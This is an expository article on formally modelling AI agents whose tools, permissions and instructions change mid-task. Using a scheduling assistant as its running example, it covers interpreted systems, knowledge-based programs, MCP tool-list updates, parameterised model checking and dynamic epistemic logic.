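# Formal models of AI agents whose knowledge and context change during deployment

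## What can change while an AI agent is running?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a task over many steps by repeatedly taking in information about its surroundings, choosing an action and observing the result. In many current agents, a large language model chooses the actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions provided by other software, such as a calendar or a mail program. This setup rarely stays fixed for long. An operator may add or remove a tool in the middle of a task, a user may change the instructions, and calendars and mail servers change on their own. Researchers in logic, planning and software verification build mathematical models of agents to prove, for example, that an agent never sends a message without permission. Because these proofs are about the model, how useful they are depends on whether the model still fits the agent after a change.

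An AI agent's *configuration* consists of the tools, permissions, instructions and stored memory in force at a given moment, and it can change while the agent is running. For example, a scheduling assistant for one user might start with two tools, `read_calendar` and `send_mail`, and a standing instruction, "confirm by mail". While it is arranging a meeting, the operator withdraws `send_mail`, adds `book_room`, and replaces the instruction with "ask the user before confirming". These changes need not happen all at once. If the operator withdraws `send_mail` before replacing the instruction, the assistant is still instructed to confirm by mail but has no tool for sending it until the new instruction arrives.

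### States, runs and specifications

A *state* describes everything the modeller has chosen to track at one moment, such as whether the participants have agreed on a time and whether a confirmation has been sent. An *action* takes the system from one state to another. A *transition system* consists of a set S of states, some of them marked as possible starting points; a set Act of actions; a relation containing the triple (s, a, t) whenever action a, performed in state s, can lead to state t; and a labelling that specifies which basic statements are true in each state. If the relation contains both (s, a, t) and (s, a, u), where t and u are different states, then a has more than one possible outcome in s, just as an email may arrive or bounce. If no triple begins with s and a, then a is unavailable in s.

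A *run*, also called a trace or a path, is one complete possible history of the system, written as an infinite sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, and so on. A system that has finished repeats its last state. A *policy* is a rule that takes what the agent has observed so far and returns its next action, or probabilities over actions if the agent randomises. Once a policy is fixed, only the runs in which the agent follows it can occur.

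A *specification* is a condition on runs, and a system meets it when every possible run does. Temporal logic supplies four operators for writing such conditions. Each is true or false at a position i of a run:

- "next φ" is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- "always φ" is true at i if φ is true at every position from i onwards.
- "eventually φ" is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later position.
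- "φ until ψ" is true at i if ψ is true at some position j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

The assistant's first instruction can be written as "always (agreed → eventually mailed)", which means that whenever the participants have agreed on a time, a confirming mail eventually follows. The replacement instruction can be written as "((not confirmed) until approved) or always (not confirmed)". It includes the alternative "always (not confirmed)" because, by the definition above, "(not confirmed) until approved" is true only if approval comes at some point. Without this alternative, a user who never answers would make the formula false, although the assistant did nothing wrong by waiting.

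### What an agent knows

A transition system describes what happens, but not whether the agent can tell what has happened. Logicians represent that with an *epistemic model*, which consists of a set of possible worlds, the basic facts true in each, and, for every agent, a relation linking the worlds that agent cannot tell apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* defines an agent as knowing a proposition in a given world exactly when the proposition is true in every world the agent considers possible there. For knowledge, as opposed to belief, the relation must be an equivalence relation, which among other things links every world to itself. The agent therefore can never rule out the world it is actually in, so whatever it knows is true.

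A model with two possible worlds illustrates this. In world w the tool `send_mail` is available, and in world v the operator has withdrawn it. The operator can tell the two worlds apart, but the assistant cannot. Suppose v is the actual world. The operator considers only v possible and so knows that the tool is gone. The assistant considers both worlds possible, so it does not know whether it has the tool. It does know that the operator knows, because in both worlds the operator knows whether the tool is available.

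Defining knowledge as truth in every open world is an idealisation, and a strong one for language models. Anything that follows logically from statements true in every open world is also true in every open world. An agent in such a model therefore knows everything that follows from what it knows, which no language model does. It is safer to read "the assistant knows X" as "the information that has reached the assistant implies X", which leaves open whether the assistant would conclude X if asked.

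### Six kinds of change

We can group what may change during a run by the part of the formal description it affects.

| What changes | In the scheduling example | Part of the description affected |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows | The assistant reads the calendar and learns that Tuesday at ten is free | The worlds the agent cannot rule out |
| Facts in the world | A colleague takes the Tuesday slot | The basic statements that are true |
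| Available tools | The operator withdraws `send_mail` and adds `book_room` | The actions the agent can perform |
| Instructions or goals | "Ask the user before confirming" replaces "confirm by mail" | The specification, and the input to the policy |
| How the environment responds | The mail server starts to hold messages for an hour before delivery | The states to which an action can lead |
| The agent's own program | The developer swaps the language model for a newer one | The policy |

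A single event often falls under several rows, but one kind of change can also happen without another. The colleague's booking changes a fact but not the assistant's information, so what the assistant read a minute ago is now out of date. Logicians of knowledge started with the opposite case, in which information changes but the facts do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their models of communication usually leave the physical facts unchanged.

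A change in the environment can also have the same effect as a change in the agent's tools. If `send_mail` stays on the assistant's list but every call to it fails, the user gets no mail, just as if the operator had withdrawn the tool. The two cases differ formally because the broken tool is still an available action. An agent that plans ahead can still choose it, so it will behave differently than if the tool had been withdrawn.

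In an agent built on a language model, the instructions are text that the model receives, and the program is the model itself. A new instruction gives the same program a different input. The agent's behaviour may change completely, but its policy, the function from everything observed so far to the next action, need not change. The new instruction does change the standard by which the operator judges the run, though presumably only from that moment on. A confirmation that the assistant mailed under the old instruction does not breach the new one, but it will wrongly count as a breach under a specification that ignores when the instruction changed.

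### A change of state and a change of model

When the operator withdraws `send_mail`, we can say either that the system has moved to a new state of the same model or that the old model is obsolete and a new one is needed. The table leaves this choice open, and most of the theory depends on it.

Either answer can work. Under the first, the modeller includes the configuration in the state. Three tools, each present or absent, and two possible instructions give 2³ × 2 = 16 configurations, and a full state pairs one of these with the facts about the meeting. The operator's withdrawal of `send_mail` is then an ordinary transition from a state with the tool to a state without it. It changes the current state but not the sets S and Act or the transition relation. This is a *fixed-run model*, which specifies every possible run in advance, including every possible change. The best-known example is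 interpreted systems, which also specify which states each agent can tell apart.

On the second answer, the modeller begins with a model M in which the assistant's only actions are `read_calendar` and `send_mail`. The operator's intervention turns M into a different model, M′, with a different set of actions, and later claims are evaluated in M′. This is the *model-updating approach*. In the two-world example, suppose the operator truthfully tells the assistant that `send_mail` is gone. The update deletes world w, leaving only v, so the assistant now knows that it lacks the tool. Logics of this family have a logical operator meaning "after this event, φ is true", which is evaluated by checking φ in the updated model. For events less public than an announcement, they use event models, which also describe what each agent can tell about the event. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws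 the same contrast between two traditions in the logic of knowledge, one that models change by the progression of time and one that transforms the model, and adds that the phenomena they study largely overlap.

The choice of model can change whether a formula is true. Suppose the assistant's policy is to send a mail as soon as the participants agree on a time, and suppose mail never fails. In M, "always (agreed → eventually mailed)" is true because the operator never withdraws `send_mail` in any run. In the fixed-run model with 16 configurations, the same formula is false because there is a run in which the operator withdraws `send_mail` just after the agreement and never restores it, so the mail never goes out. "Always" covers only the futures in the model, and in M these are all futures in which nobody changes the tools. Anyone relying on a verified "always" therefore needs to know which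 changes the model allowed for.

A modeller who uses a fixed set of runs must anticipate `book_room` before the operator adds it, because the model can't represent a tool that appears in none of its runs. The model-updating approach can add the tool when it arrives, but someone has to supply the rule that produces M′, and a proof about M does not by itself establish anything about M′.

### How the tools of a working agent change

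The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools, explicitly allows the list of tools to change. OpenAI standardised structured tool calls within its own interface in June 2023. Anthropic generalised the idea in November 2024 into MCP, which is independent of any vendor, as Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) recount in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*. In MCP, the *server* is the software that offers the tools, and the *client* is the part of the application that communicates with the server on the language model's behalf.

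Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the set of tools available to a client to change over time. When a client sends a `tools/list` request, the server must return the tools currently available to that client, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The list may be empty. A server that has declared the `listChanged` capability should send `notifications/tools/list_changed` when the set changes, but only to clients that have opened a subscription and asked for this type of notification. The notification doesn't include the new list or name the tool that was added or removed, so the client has to send `tools/list` again and compare the new list with the old one. These rules are from the current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, and the project's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) targets 30 March 2027 for the next version.

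The July version also narrowed what the tool list may depend on. In the previous version, from November 2025, two connections to the same server could show different tools. This is no longer allowed, according to the change log from Model Context Protocol (2026). A server may still show different tools to callers with different credentials, but a request on a connection may no longer change the list as a side effect. Formally, the tool part of the configuration now depends only on the time and the caller's credentials, whereas before it could also depend on the connection's history. The change affects designs that people want to use, such as two described by a participant in *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor. In one, a server offers a single discovery tool at first and registers the rest once the user or agent opts in. In the other, a server offers only a login tool until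 the user has signed in. The login design can still work if signing in gives the caller new credentials. The discovery design seems to conflict with the new rule when opting in is itself a tool call.

An agent may not learn immediately that its tools have changed. A client may keep a copy of the tool list, and the server sets `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat that copy as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this value "a freshness hint, not a guarantee", because the server may change its tools before the time is up. A change notification makes the copy stale immediately, but a client without a subscription does not receive one. Servers deliver long lists in pages, and the protocol does not guarantee that the pages are consistent with one another. If the tools change between two page requests, the client may see duplicates or gaps, and may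 end up with a combination of tools that the server never offered at any one time.

The list then has to reach the language model, normally as text. Dunkel (2026) estimates in *DADL* that showing a model all 1,833 tools in his own catalogue takes about 142,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). His alternative shows the model two general operations, one to search the catalogue and one to execute what the search finds. This takes about 1,000 tokens, not counting those needed for each use. Because the two operations are fixed, the agent's list of actions stays the same when the operator adds tools to the catalogue or removes them. The change appears in the search results instead, so the same intervention belongs in the fifth row of the table rather than the third.

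Suppose the scheduling assistant gets its tools through MCP. Its client fetches the tool list at 9:00 with a `ttlMs` of 300,000 (five minutes) and has no subscription. At 9:02, the operator withdraws `send_mail` and adds `book_room`. At 9:03, the assistant tries to confirm the meeting by mail, and the server returns an "Unknown tool" error. The client may then fetch the list early, and it may pass the error to the language model, but the specification requires neither. The failed call reveals the withdrawal, but the addition causes no error, because the assistant will not call a tool it does not know about. It cannot use `book_room` until the client next fetches the list. The new instruction is not part of the tool list, so if the operator delivers it separately, it may reach the assistant before either of the other changes or well after both.

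## Can a fixed set of possible runs represent a changing agent?

Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out the standard fixed-run model of knowledge in their 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*. Their interpreted systems describe agents that act concurrently, each with access to only part of what is going on. An assistant still working from an old tool list has this kind of partial access.

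### The parts of an interpreted system

Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, give a compact version of the definitions:

- At each moment, every agent i has a *local state* ℓᵢ, which holds the information available to that agent. The environment has a state ℓₑ, which holds everything else that matters. Together they form the *global state* (ℓₑ, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ).
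- A *protocol* assigns to each local state of an agent a nonempty set of actions, and the agent performs one of them. It is a policy that depends only on the local state. The environment has a protocol too, which can express that messages may get lost or, in the scheduling example, that the operator may withdraw a tool.
- A *transition function* takes the current global state and the actions that the agents and the environment perform together, and returns the next global state.
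- A *run* r assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Round m is the step from time m − 1 to time m. A *point* (r, m) is a run together with a time.
- A *system* is the set of all runs that the protocols can generate from the permitted initial states. An interpreted system adds a rule that says which basic statements are true in each global state.

Agent i *knows* φ at the point (r, m), written Kᵢφ, if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system where i has the same local state as at (r, m). The two points may lie in different runs and at different times, so an agent with no clock in its local state may not know what time it is. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* explains that every interpreted system yields an epistemic model because having the same local state is an equivalence relation. The contents of the local states determine the links between worlds, so the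 effect of a change on an agent's knowledge depends on where in the global state the modeller records it.

### The withdrawal of `send_mail`, recorded and unrecorded

In *Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems*, Abd Alrahman and Piterman (2021) model factory robots that form teams while they work, and make the robots' configuration part of the global state. Each robot has a variable that stores the communication channel it listens to, and a recruitment message changes this variable. One true-or-false variable is enough to represent a tool, but the modeller has to decide whether it belongs only to the environment's state or also to the assistant's.

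Suppose a system has two possible runs, r and r′. In both, `send_mail` is on the server at time 0, and the participants have not agreed on a meeting time until round 1. The operator withdraws `send_mail` during round 1 of r′ and makes no other changes in either run. The assistant's local state includes a clock.

| | Local state records the withdrawal | Local state does not record it |
|---|---|---|
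| Local state at (r, 1) | (1, agreed, mail on) | (1, agreed) |
| Local state at (r′, 1) | (1, agreed, mail off) | (1, agreed) |
| Points the assistant considers possible at (r′, 1) | (r′, 1) | (r, 1) and (r′, 1) |
| Does it know at (r′, 1) that the tool is gone? | Yes | No |

The right-hand column also limits what the assistant can do. Its local state is the same at (r, 1) and (r′, 1), so its protocol must permit the same actions at both. If the protocol permits `send_mail` in r, it also permits it in r′, where the transition function must make the call produce an error. An agent in an interpreted system can therefore always tell which actions its protocol permits. If an action is withdrawn and the agent hasn't noticed, the modeller has to represent the action as still available but failing.

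Suppose the assistant in the right-hand column calls `send_mail` in round 2. At time 2 its local state is (2, agreed, sent) in r and (2, agreed, error) in r′. The error occurs only in r′, so in r′ the assistant knows the tool is gone. But if the modeller adds a third run, in which the tool is present and a server fault produces the same error message, the assistant in r′ no longer knows this, although nothing in r′ has changed. An agent's knowledge in one run therefore depends on which other runs the modeller includes. It also depends on what the local state retains. Interpreted systems do not require perfect recall, so the assistant may lose the knowledge if it later discards the error message.

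### Programs that test what an agent knows

A *knowledge-based program* makes an agent's action depend on what the agent knows. Once the participants have agreed, the assistant might follow the program "if K(`send_mail` is available) then call `send_mail`, else leave the confirmation to the user". If its local state records the withdrawal, the assistant sends the mail in r and leaves the confirmation to the user in r′. If its local state doesn't record the withdrawal, the assistant leaves the confirmation to the user in both runs, even though the tool works in r. It therefore never makes the call that would have shown whether the tool was available.

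Halpern and Moses illustrate the appeal of knowledge-based programs with a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver. An ordinary program has the sender repeat the bit every round until an acknowledgement arrives. A knowledge-based program has the sender repeat the bit until it knows that the receiver has it, without specifying how the sender learns this. If every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive, the ordinary program sends the bit ten times, because the first acknowledgement arrives ten rounds after the first copy is sent. The knowledge-based program sends it five times, because after five rounds the sender knows that the first copy has arrived.

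No protocol can follow a program that goes further and lets the sender stop as soon as it knows that the receiver will *eventually* have the bit, even though it seems that sending the bit once should be enough. If the sender is going to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so the program requires it not to send. If it is never going to send the bit, the bit will not arrive, so the program requires it to send. Halpern and Moses mention that a draft of the 1995 textbook used this program, and that it took them several months to realise there was a problem.

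The difficulty is that a test for knowledge depends on the set of runs, and the set of runs depends on what the agent does. A protocol P *implements* a knowledge-based program if P takes the actions that the program prescribes when its tests for knowledge are evaluated in the set of all runs of P. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) describes this definition as apparently circular, but not viciously so.

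A knowledge-based program may have no implementation, one or several. "Send the mail if you know that it will eventually go out, otherwise wait" has several, because a protocol that always sends and one that never sends both satisfy the definition. Some known conditions guarantee exactly one, and according to *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications*, many programs of interest meet them. Someone who writes an agent's instructions in terms of what it knows should first check that they have exactly one implementation, since otherwise they may not determine what the agent does.

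### Changing permissions in a conference review system

*Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2013) uses interpreted systems to model software in which permission to read a record can change over time. Its main example is a system for reviewing conference papers, in which Alice is both a reviewer and an author. She can see how many papers each reviewer has and which papers they are, except for her own. If a colleague has five papers and Alice can see only four of them, she can work out that he is reviewing hers, even though she never had permission to read that information.

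An agent's local state in an interpreted system always consists of the same variables, but a read permission adds information to that state only while the permission lasts. Koleini and colleagues therefore gave each agent two extra variables for every fact p that the policy mentions. The variable p_read is true when the agent may currently read p, and p_loc is the agent's own copy of p. They altered the transitions so that p_loc equals p whenever p_read is true. An agent with permission to read p therefore knows whether p is true, because all reachable states in which it has the same local state have the same values of p_read and p_loc, and so of p.

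To achieve this, they replaced each action that changes p with two versions, one for when the agent may read p afterwards and one for when it may not. An action that doesn't change p but affects the permission to read it becomes three versions, one for when the agent may read p and p is true, one for when it may read p and p is false, and one for when it may not read p. When permission ends, p_read becomes false and p_loc keeps its last value, so the agent has a copy of p that may go out of date, like an MCP client's stored tool list.

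They then checked the model with MCMAS, a model checker for temporal, epistemic and strategic properties of multi-agent systems (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2017). One query tested whether, once all papers have reviewers, a paper's author can never know who is reviewing it. MCMAS found that this property fails and returned a sequence of actions by which the author finds out. Two earlier tools, RW and PoliVer, could not detect this leak because in their models an agent knows only what it has read or written. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that loses a tool for reading data. To determine whether it can still work out the data from its other tools, we have to check all the runs consistent with its local state, because a list of its permissions is not enough.

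### Agents that join and leave

Variables for individual tools work as long as the modeller can list the tools. They help less when whole agents come and go, for instance when an unknown number of assistants use the same calendar. A *parameterised model* describes one template agent and leaves the number of copies, n, unspecified. A property holds for the model if it holds for every n. Checking each n in turn would never end, and no algorithm can decide for all parameterised systems whether a property holds.

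Researchers get around this in some cases by proving a *cutoff*, a number c such that a property true with c agents is true with any larger number. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, proved one for a class with these restrictions:

- All agents are copies of one template with finitely many states.
- Either all agents perform an action together, or one agent performs it alone and changes only its own local state.
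- The property concerns all runs, not the existence of some run. It may say that an agent knows something but not that an agent fails to know something.
- The property doesn't use "next", because a formula with "next" can count the agents.

For this class, the cutoff is the number of different agents that the property mentions. If the property is about any two agents i and j, checking two agents is enough. The proof shows that additional agents make no difference by having each of them copy what agent 1 does, one after another. The extra steps this adds don't change whether a formula without "next" is true.

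Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested the result on robots that move along separate tracks with position sensors that may be off by one. A robot halts when its sensor reads 3 or more, and the goal region covers positions 2 to 4. The property to be checked was that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. With 90 robots, MCMAS had not finished building the model after an hour. Their extension of MCMAS checked two robots in under 0.1 seconds, which establishes the property for any number of robots.

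The restrictions exclude a good deal, including secrecy properties like the one about reviewers, which says that an agent does not know something. They also exclude a meeting room that one assistant books and thereby denies to the others, because an action by one agent alone cannot affect anyone else. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, summarise earlier results for templates that also interact with an environment. The question is decidable if the environment interacts only with all agents at once, or with all agents of one template. If it can also interact with a single agent, as in booking a room, the method works only when a cutoff exists. It first tests for a cutoff and stops without an answer if the test fails. This is a serious restriction, because many parameterised systems have no cutoff even for basic properties,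 as *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) notes.

Felli and colleagues search backwards from the unwanted states instead of using cutoffs. They use logical formulas to describe infinitely many configurations at once. The search is guaranteed to end if the action rules and the unwanted states meet a condition on their form. The method checks only whether an unwanted state is reachable, so it cannot be used to answer questions about knowledge.

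In a parameterised model, the number of agents n can take any value but stays fixed throughout each run, so no agent can join partway through. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) removes this limit by adding two kinds of transition to interpreted systems. One adds a new agent in the initial local state, with an identity that no agent has had before, and the other removes an agent from the global state. The paper assumes that each run involves finitely many agents but sets no upper bound on their number.

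Checking temporal and epistemic properties of these open systems is undecidable, even without the "next" operator. The proof uses agents to simulate a simple computer that stores numbers in counters. The number of agents assigned to a counter represents its value, which can fall spontaneously, corresponding to agents leaving. The paper that proves this also identifies one class of open systems for which the problem is decidable and gives a partial procedure for another.

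Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio, in *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, allow infinitely many agents over time but only finitely many at any moment. Verification is undecidable in general, but under certain conditions a system that bounds the number of agents present at once has a finite model that satisfies the same formulas. Capping the number of simultaneous assistants may therefore make a deployment easier to verify, even if different assistants keep arriving.

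These two approaches differ in how they treat agents that have left. In Belardinelli and colleagues' model, an absent agent knows everything, because it considers no state possible and so no claim can fail in a state it considers possible. Kouvaros and colleagues instead treat an absent agent as knowing nothing. A requirement that a named assistant "always knows the current instruction" can therefore hold in the first model and fail in the second once the assistant has left.

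### What it costs to list every configuration

When one set of runs includes all changes, the modeller can answer every question about the future, including questions that combine time and knowledge, without building a new model each time something changes. An operator might ask whether the assistant will always eventually find out that `send_mail` is gone. In the example where the local state does not record the withdrawal, the answer is yes if the assistant calls the tool after the participants agree, and no if it follows the cautious knowledge-based program.

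The disadvantage is the number of states. If each of k tools can be present or absent, including every combination can multiply that number by up to 2ᵏ, which is 1,024 for ten tools and 1,048,576 for twenty. The factor is smaller if some combinations never occur, for example because the operator always adds or removes certain tools together. For Dunkel's catalogue of 1,833 tools, 2ᵏ has 552 digits.

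*Symbolic* model checkers such as MCMAS avoid listing states one by one by representing sets of states as formulas, which they store as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams. With twenty tools, for example, a condition on a single variable describes all 524,288 combinations that lack `send_mail`. Kouvaros and Lomuscio put the capacity of symbolic checkers at around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. Fifty independent tools produce roughly that many states if the state contains nothing else. Abd Alrahman and Piterman prove that model checking for their reconfigurable robots needs only memory polynomial in the size of the description, although the full graph of states can be exponentially larger. The computation may still take exponential time.

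*Abstraction* makes the model smaller. Koleini and colleagues hide some of the variables and merge all states that differ only in those. The smaller model permits every transition that any of the merged states permits, so any property of the right form that is true in the smaller model is also true in the original. If the property is false in the smaller model, their tool checks whether the counterexample can occur in the original. If it can't, the tool restores some of the hidden variables and tries again. This cut the time from about 6,576 seconds to 148 for the query about whether an author can never learn who the reviewer is, and from about 6,546 seconds to 174 for a second query about whether the author can always find out. In the scheduling example, a modeller who only wants to check whether the assistant waits for approval before mailing could hide most of the other tools.

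The method is less reliable for secrecy. Hiding part of an agent's local state makes the agent seem to know less than it does, so a model with hidden variables may pass a secrecy check that the original model fails. For the reviewer query, Koleini and colleagues therefore had the user choose which variables to restore, until the tool found a real leak or the agent's whole local state was visible. Symbolic methods and abstraction answer much of the objection about size, but how much they help depends on the property and on how the variables interact, so it can't be judged from the number of tools alone.

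### Changes that are missing from the runs

Neither technique helps with a change that the modeller left out of the runs, and the omission also affects what the agents in the model know. Whatever is true at every point of a system is, by definition, known to every agent at every point. If the modeller includes no run in which someone withdraws `send_mail`, the assistant in the model *knows* that nobody will ever withdraw it, and any knowledge-based program that tests for this knowledge will act on it.

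The same holds for the agent's own behaviour. The usual system for a protocol P contains only the runs that P generates, so the agents know that everyone follows P. A developer who swaps the language model during a task produces a run outside this set. Halpern and Moses found a related limit in the case of the sender that should send its bit only once. The sender needs to know whether the bit would still arrive *if it sent nothing now*, but when it does send, no run of its protocol shows what would have happened otherwise. They evaluate such claims in a larger system that contains every run possible under any protocol, and rank the runs so that those generated by P are the most plausible. The sender then believes, rather than knows, that it follows P, and in the five-round example it sends the bit once.

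The larger system covers departures from the protocol, but only ones that use actions already in the model. A modeller could cover `book_room` in advance by adding a placeholder for unknown tools, an action with unrestricted effects, but the model would then lose most useful guarantees. For example, "the assistant never sends mail without approval" would be false, because an unknown tool might send mail without approval.

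When a change falls outside the model, the amount of repair depends on how the modeller built the model. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Męski and Szreter, 2013) proposes measuring a model's openness by the smallest transformation needed to add or remove an agent. In the paper's example of trains that share a tunnel, the controller has a separate state for each train it may admit, so adding a train means changing the controller too. The paper also lets a model contain names for agents that are not yet present, which makes later additions easier. For an assistant, the modeller could similarly keep each tool's effects in a separate part of the transition function, so that `book_room` could be added without rewriting the rest. The result would still be a new system with new runs.

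## How does a model that updates with each event work?

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) includes a general rule for building new models. The modeller describes an event, and the rule computes the next model from the current one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plaza published the first such logic in 1989, for public announcements only. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld added private announcements, and in 1998 Baltag, Moss and Solecki devised the event models that most later work uses.

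### Public announcements

A public announcement is a true statement that reaches every agent and whose arrival is *common knowledge*: everyone knows that it arrived, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. The formula [φ!]ψ means "after the public announcement of φ, ψ is true". If φ is false at the current world, the formula counts as true, because nobody could truthfully announce φ there. Otherwise, we delete every world where φ is false, along with its links, and check whether ψ is true at the current world in the smaller model.

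An announcement can make itself false. Suppose the operator tells the assistant, "`send_mail` is gone and you don't know it." In the earlier two-world example, this is true when the operator says it, but the announcement ends the assistant's ignorance, so the second half becomes false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) calls such formulas unsuccessful. A modeller therefore can't assume that a true announcement stays true, although an announced basic statement does stay true until an event changes it.

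Public announcements cover few of the changes a working assistant encounters. An MCP change notification isn't public, because only subscribed clients receive it. Withdrawing a tool changes a fact, so it isn't an announcement.

### Event models and product update

Baltag, Moss and Solecki noticed that agents can be unsure which event has occurred in the same way as they can be unsure which world they are in, so similar structures can represent both. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2018), in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, use a version that also lets events change facts. Their event models have four parts:

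- a finite set of events;
- for each agent, a relation that links every event e to the events the agent considers possible when e occurs;
- for each event e, a *precondition* pre(e), a formula that must be true for e to occur;
- for each event e and basic statement p, a *postcondition* post(e)(p), a formula whose truth value before the event becomes the truth value of p after it. For all but finitely many basic statements this formula is p itself, which leaves p as it was.

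A public announcement of φ is the special case with only one event. The event's precondition is φ, it changes no facts, and every agent recognises it when it occurs.

*Product update* combines an epistemic model M with an event model to give the next epistemic model:

- **Worlds.** There is a new world (w, e) for each world w of M and each event e such that pre(e) is true at w.
- **Relations.** An agent considers (v, f) possible at (w, e) if and only if it considered v possible at w and considers f possible when e occurs.
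- **Valuation.** A basic statement p is true at (w, e) if and only if post(e)(p) was true at w in M.

If w was the actual world and e is the event that occurs, then (w, e) is the new actual world. The formula [e]ψ means "after e, ψ is true". It is true at w if pre(e) is false at w or ψ is true at (w, e). Under the rule for relations, an agent's uncertainty comes from what it did not know before the event and what it cannot tell about the event. The rule also builds in perfect recall and a common clock.

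### The withdrawal of `send_mail`, step by step

Let M have a single world w, and let p be the statement "the assistant is permitted to use `send_mail`", which is true at w. The operator and the assistant both consider only w possible, so both know p.

The event model has two events, `withdraw` and `nothing`. The postcondition of `withdraw` sets p to false, while `nothing` changes no facts. Either event can occur in any world, so both preconditions are the constant "true". The operator always knows which event has occurred, but the assistant considers both possible whichever one occurs. In this example, the operator does withdraw the permission.

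1. World w satisfies both preconditions, so there are two new worlds, (w, `withdraw`) and (w, `nothing`). The actual one is (w, `withdraw`).
2. At (w, `withdraw`), p is false, because the postcondition says so. At (w, `nothing`), p keeps the value it had at w, which was true.
3. Each agent considered w possible at w, so the new links depend only on the events. The operator considers only (w, `withdraw`) possible when that is the actual world, and only (w, `nothing`) when that is. The assistant considers both worlds possible at each of them.

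At the actual world, the operator considers only (w, `withdraw`) possible. p is false there, so the operator knows the permission is gone. The assistant also considers (w, `nothing`) possible, where p is true, so it does not know whether it still has the permission. The links are the same as in the earlier two-world example, but here they follow from a description of what the operator did. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi have an event model of the same shape, in which one player may have flipped a coin and the other cannot tell whether he did.

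The assistant knew p before the event and no longer does, although it has forgotten nothing. When events can change facts, an agent that cannot rule out such a change may lose knowledge it had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that in DEL, an agent that knows a fact knows it forever, which is right for events that only convey information.

A later event can restore this knowledge, such as an error when the assistant calls `send_mail` in the operator's presence. If the error can occur only when the permission is missing, its precondition is "not p". Only the world (w, `withdraw`) satisfies that precondition, so only that world remains. To allow for a server fault, the modeller weakens the precondition instead of adding a run, and both worlds remain.

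### When the assistant suspects nothing

An assistant that fetched its tool list a minute ago may assume that nothing has changed since. To model this, we change one part of the event model so that the assistant considers only `nothing` possible, whether `withdraw` or `nothing` occurs.

Product update produces the same two worlds with the same facts, but at (w, `withdraw`) the assistant now considers only (w, `nothing`) possible. It therefore wrongly believes that it may send mail. It also wrongly believes that the operator agrees, because at (w, `nothing`) the operator believes that the permission is in force.

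The assistant no longer considers the actual world possible, so its relation is not an equivalence relation and represents belief instead of knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi point out that DEL is more general than interpreted systems in this respect. An interpreted system can represent a false belief only with an added component, such as Halpern and Moses's ranking of runs by plausibility.

If the operator now truthfully announces that the permission has gone, the announcement deletes (w, `nothing`), the only world the assistant considered possible. The assistant then considers no world possible, so it believes every statement, including contradictions. Revising the assistant's false belief sensibly takes more structure than a set of links. The operator can avoid this problem by openly withdrawing the permission again instead of announcing that it has gone. A public event that sets p to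 false deletes no worlds and makes p false in both, so the assistant correctly believes that it may not send mail. It still wrongly believes that it had permission until that moment.

### Calculating the effect of an event in advance

*Reduction axioms* make it possible to work out what will be true after an event without building the new model. Each one turns a claim about the situation after an event into simpler claims:

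- [e]p is equivalent to pre(e) → post(e)(p), for a basic statement p.
- [e]¬φ is equivalent to pre(e) → ¬[e]φ.
- [e](φ ∧ ψ) is equivalent to [e]φ ∧ [e]ψ.
- [e]Kᵢφ is equivalent to pre(e) → the conjunction of Kᵢ[f]φ for all events f that agent i considers possible when e occurs.

Under the last axiom, an agent unsure what happened knows φ afterwards only if it knew beforehand that each event it now considers possible would make φ true.

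This axiom shows when the assistant will know, after `withdraw`, that its permission has gone. In the version where it can't tell the events apart, [`withdraw`]K¬p reduces to K[`withdraw`]¬p ∧ K[`nothing`]¬p, where K stands for the assistant's knowledge. The first part is always true, because `withdraw` always makes p false. The second reduces to K¬p, because `nothing` doesn't change p. So the assistant will know that it has no permission only if it already knew this before the event. In the version where it doesn't suspect a withdrawal, it believes after `withdraw` that it has permission exactly if it believed so before.

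Applying the axioms repeatedly removes every event from the formula, so any claim about what will be true after a given sequence of events is equivalent to a claim about the current model. Completeness proofs for these logics rely on this equivalence and on the completeness of ordinary epistemic logic.

This reduction fails when the language can express common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no formula without announcements is equivalent to "after p is announced, q is common knowledge". Van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi restored the reduction in 2006 with a more general operator, common knowledge of φ relative to ψ. It requires φ to be true at the end of every chain of links that passes only through worlds where ψ is true.

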